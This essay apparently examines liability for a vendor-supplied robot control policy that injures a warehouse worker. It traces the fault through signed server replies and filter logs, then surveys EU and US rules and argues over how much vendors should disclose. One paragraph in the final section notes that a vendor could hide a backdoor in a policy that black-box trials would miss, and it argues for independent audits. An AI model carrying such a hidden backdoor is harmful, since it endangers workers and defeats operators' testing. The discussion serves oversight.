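Suppose a worker reaches into station 7 to free a torn box, and the gripper, moving at 1 m/s, breaks her finger. The laser scanner had detected her, so the planner had commanded the policy to move slowly, and the filter should have limited the gripper to 0.25 m/s.

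The station sends a new target every 20 milliseconds. The gripper moves 5 millimetres between targets at the permitted speed of 0.25 m/s, and 20 millimetres at 1 m/s. Investigators calculate this distance from the joint positions at four points and look for the first point where it is too large.

| Signed reply from the server | Output of the vendor's client library | Command after the filter | Measured movement | Where the error began |
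|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 5 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm | The firm's own program or filter |
| 5 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm | The vendor's client library |
| 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm | The policy or its server |
| 5 mm | 5 mm | 5 mm | 20 mm | The arm or its controller |

The records from station 7 match the first row. Since an update the previous evening, the firm's program had passed on only every fourth action, so each step was four times too long. The filter had recorded the 20-millimetre steps but let them through because an engineer had raised its speed limit for maintenance and forgotten to restore it.

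The signed reply shows that the policy was not at fault, and the record of the library's output shows the same for the vendor's other software. Without that record, the firm could have blamed the library for dropping the actions. The signature meant that the vendor did not have to trust the firm's copy of the reply.

If the records had matched the third row, investigators would next have compared the policy's hash with the one in the acceptance report. A different hash would suggest that the vendor had broken its promise of a fixed version, while a matching hash would mean that the accepted policy had made a dangerous movement. In either case, the firm's filter would have failed to stop the movement, so the two companies might share the blame.

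Under an injury clause like Intrinsic's, the firm could have to cover the worker's claim against the vendor in all four cases, so finding the cause doesn't settle who pays.

Investigators should copy the records before anyone restarts the station, since restarting may erase the policy's memory. They should also ask the vendor to preserve the exact version and its server logs. They can then replay the request to see whether the policy often returns a dangerous movement or did so only once.

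### EU law and its dates

EU law adds duties that a contract between two companies can't remove. These are the main dates as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Date | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Reports of exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| New Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | New rules for products placed on the market after this date |
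| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | New safety requirements for machines |
| AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties, including secure design and component lists |
| AI Act | 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The two AI Act dates come from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

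The Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, replaces a directive from 2006. Makers must protect safety software against tampering and enable a log of the versions installed after sale, covering five years from each installation. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and records of safety decisions must be kept for a year. It is debatable whether a policy with fixed weights counts as self-evolving. Both kinds of record are meant to show authorities that the machine complies, so the renter still needs a contractual right to see them.

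When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires it to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send them a fuller notification within 72 hours, and inform affected users. This duty also covers products already on sale, but it doesn't apply to a flaw that a researcher has found and nobody has exploited. The vendor's client library may count as a product, and the server it depends on may count as part of that product. A robot maker isn't automatically responsible for a policy server that an unrelated company designed.

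**The AI Act**, Regulation 2024/1689, treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. A policy that only proposes movements, while certified equipment protects people, is easier to defend as not high-risk than one that decides when to stop for a worker. Lawmakers debated leaving machinery to the Machinery Regulation, so a maker should check the amended annexes before planning around the 2028 date.

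Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) describes the company, which supplies AI software, as a component supplier under that article. That description does not give customers access, so the agreement has to list what the supplier will provide.

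### Proving that a policy was defective

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or is supplied through a cloud service. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. Since a directive works through national laws, claimants have to check how their country has adopted it.

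A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. The worker at station 7 couldn't examine five billion weights to do this, so the directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
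- If the defendant doesn't disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- If the case remains excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

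The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, the vendor could use the signed reply from station 7 to show that its policy had returned slow movements. A company that keeps poor logs may lose its best defence.

A company also can't use a contract to exclude or limit what it owes an injured person under the directive. The packing firm might agree to reimburse the vendor, but the worker can still claim from the vendor. A national accident insurer may pay her first and then seek the money from whoever is liable.

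The firm can't claim compensation under the directive for broken mugs or lost business, because the directive covers only people and excludes property used only for work. The firm has to recover those losses through its contract or other national law.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

More than one company can count as a manufacturer when one makes the arms, another supplies the policy, a third tunes it, and the packing firm assembles the stations.

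| Party | Machinery Regulation | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Arm maker | Manufacturer of the arm, often as partly completed machinery | Manufacturer of the arm |
| Policy vendor | Usually no role as manufacturer unless it sells the software as a safety component | Manufacturer of the software |
| Tuning company | Manufacturer if its changes count as a substantial modification | Manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control |
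| Packing firm | Manufacturer of the complete station | Possibly manufacturer, even if it built the station for its own use |

Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. Tuning the policy to pack a new mug would rarely qualify, but tuning it to handle knives might.

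A robot maker can use a contract to pass safety assessment on to the buyer. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) classify the Spot robot's arm as partly completed machinery, and EU and UK buyers agree to complete the safety assessment for their intended use before putting the arm into service. Buyers of a licence to program the robot's joints also acknowledge that the robot may behave in ways its documentation doesn't describe.

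If the packing firm instead tunes the policy through the vendor's own service, the vendor keeps more control and has a weaker argument that someone else changed its product. The directive is too new for courts to have ruled on such cases.

If several companies are liable for the same injury, the worker can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A robot maker can agree in advance not to recover its costs from a very small software supplier. The packing firm should ask its suppliers whether they have made such agreements and whether they have insurance.

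### US restrictions

The main US measure is the FCC's Covered List, an import blacklist that has included foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" since 28 July 2026. New products on the list can't get the authorisation that almost every device with a radio needs before sale. The FCC (2026) defines the category as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds, and applies it regardless of the maker's nationality. The packing hall's fixed arms appear to fall outside this category.

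One reason the FCC gave for restricting new foreign robots was that a foreign actor could take control of a robot remotely. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) notes that the FCC can also revoke the authorisations of robots already on sale. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the notice as allowing software and firmware updates for authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029. A buyer who expects to use a robot beyond that date should ask what will happen to its updates.

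Makers can apply for an exemption. The first two, granted in September, covered Husqvarna's robotic lawnmowers and ANSCER's warehouse robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. By 26 October, five more companies had approval. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) explains that applicants must disclose their ownership and supply chains and present a plan to move production to the United States. The government assesses the national security risk, so an exemption doesn't replace a renter's own safety tests.

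The rules were still changing in November. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that since 13 October the FCC has also refused authorisation to devices containing certain processing components from listed companies. No central list names every company whose parts trigger this rule. The FCC had also granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot, while permanent rules were pending.

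Korea JoongAng Daily's *With Chinese humanoid robots banned from U.S., can Atlas chart a path* describes a broader restriction on cars, the Connected Vehicle Rule, which bars US sales of internet-connected cars from companies owned or controlled by China or Russia. The robot listing covers devices, so a foreign control policy that runs an American-made arm over the internet doesn't itself need FCC authorisation. But the US Commerce Department has separate powers to block software linked to foreign adversaries, which it used against the antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024. The packing firm's contract should therefore let it end the agreement and take its recordings if a government order bars the vendor.

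### How much vendors should have to disclose

One argument for compulsory disclosure is that a malicious vendor can hide a backdoor that black-box trials won't find. An auditor with the weights and training records has a better chance of finding it. Another is that the renter carries most of the risk under the published terms, while the vendor holds most of the evidence. GS and colleagues, who include researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson, report that governments increasingly demand ways to validate the policies that control mobile networks, which are critical infrastructure.

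Vendors reply that disclosure could destroy the business that customers depend on. A stolen ten-gigabyte file is easy to copy and can't be recalled. If 100 customers each sent a different auditor, 100 more organisations might hold secrets that could be stolen. For such commercial reasons, GS and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to expose a vendor's policy directly.

A single auditor could inspect the policy for many customers, on the vendor's premises or inside a trusted execution environment, and take away only a signed report. This would reduce the risk of theft, but vendors and customers too often treat secrecy and handing over the weights as the only options. Customers would have to help choose the auditor and the questions, because an auditor whom the vendor selects and pays has a reason to avoid awkward findings.

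Disclosure rules should be stronger for accident records than for weights. The investigators at station 7 solved their case with a signed reply, the library's output and the filter's log, none of which would let a competitor copy the policy. A vendor has good reason to keep its weights from customers, but much less reason to refuse to show an injured person the commands its server sent to the arm.
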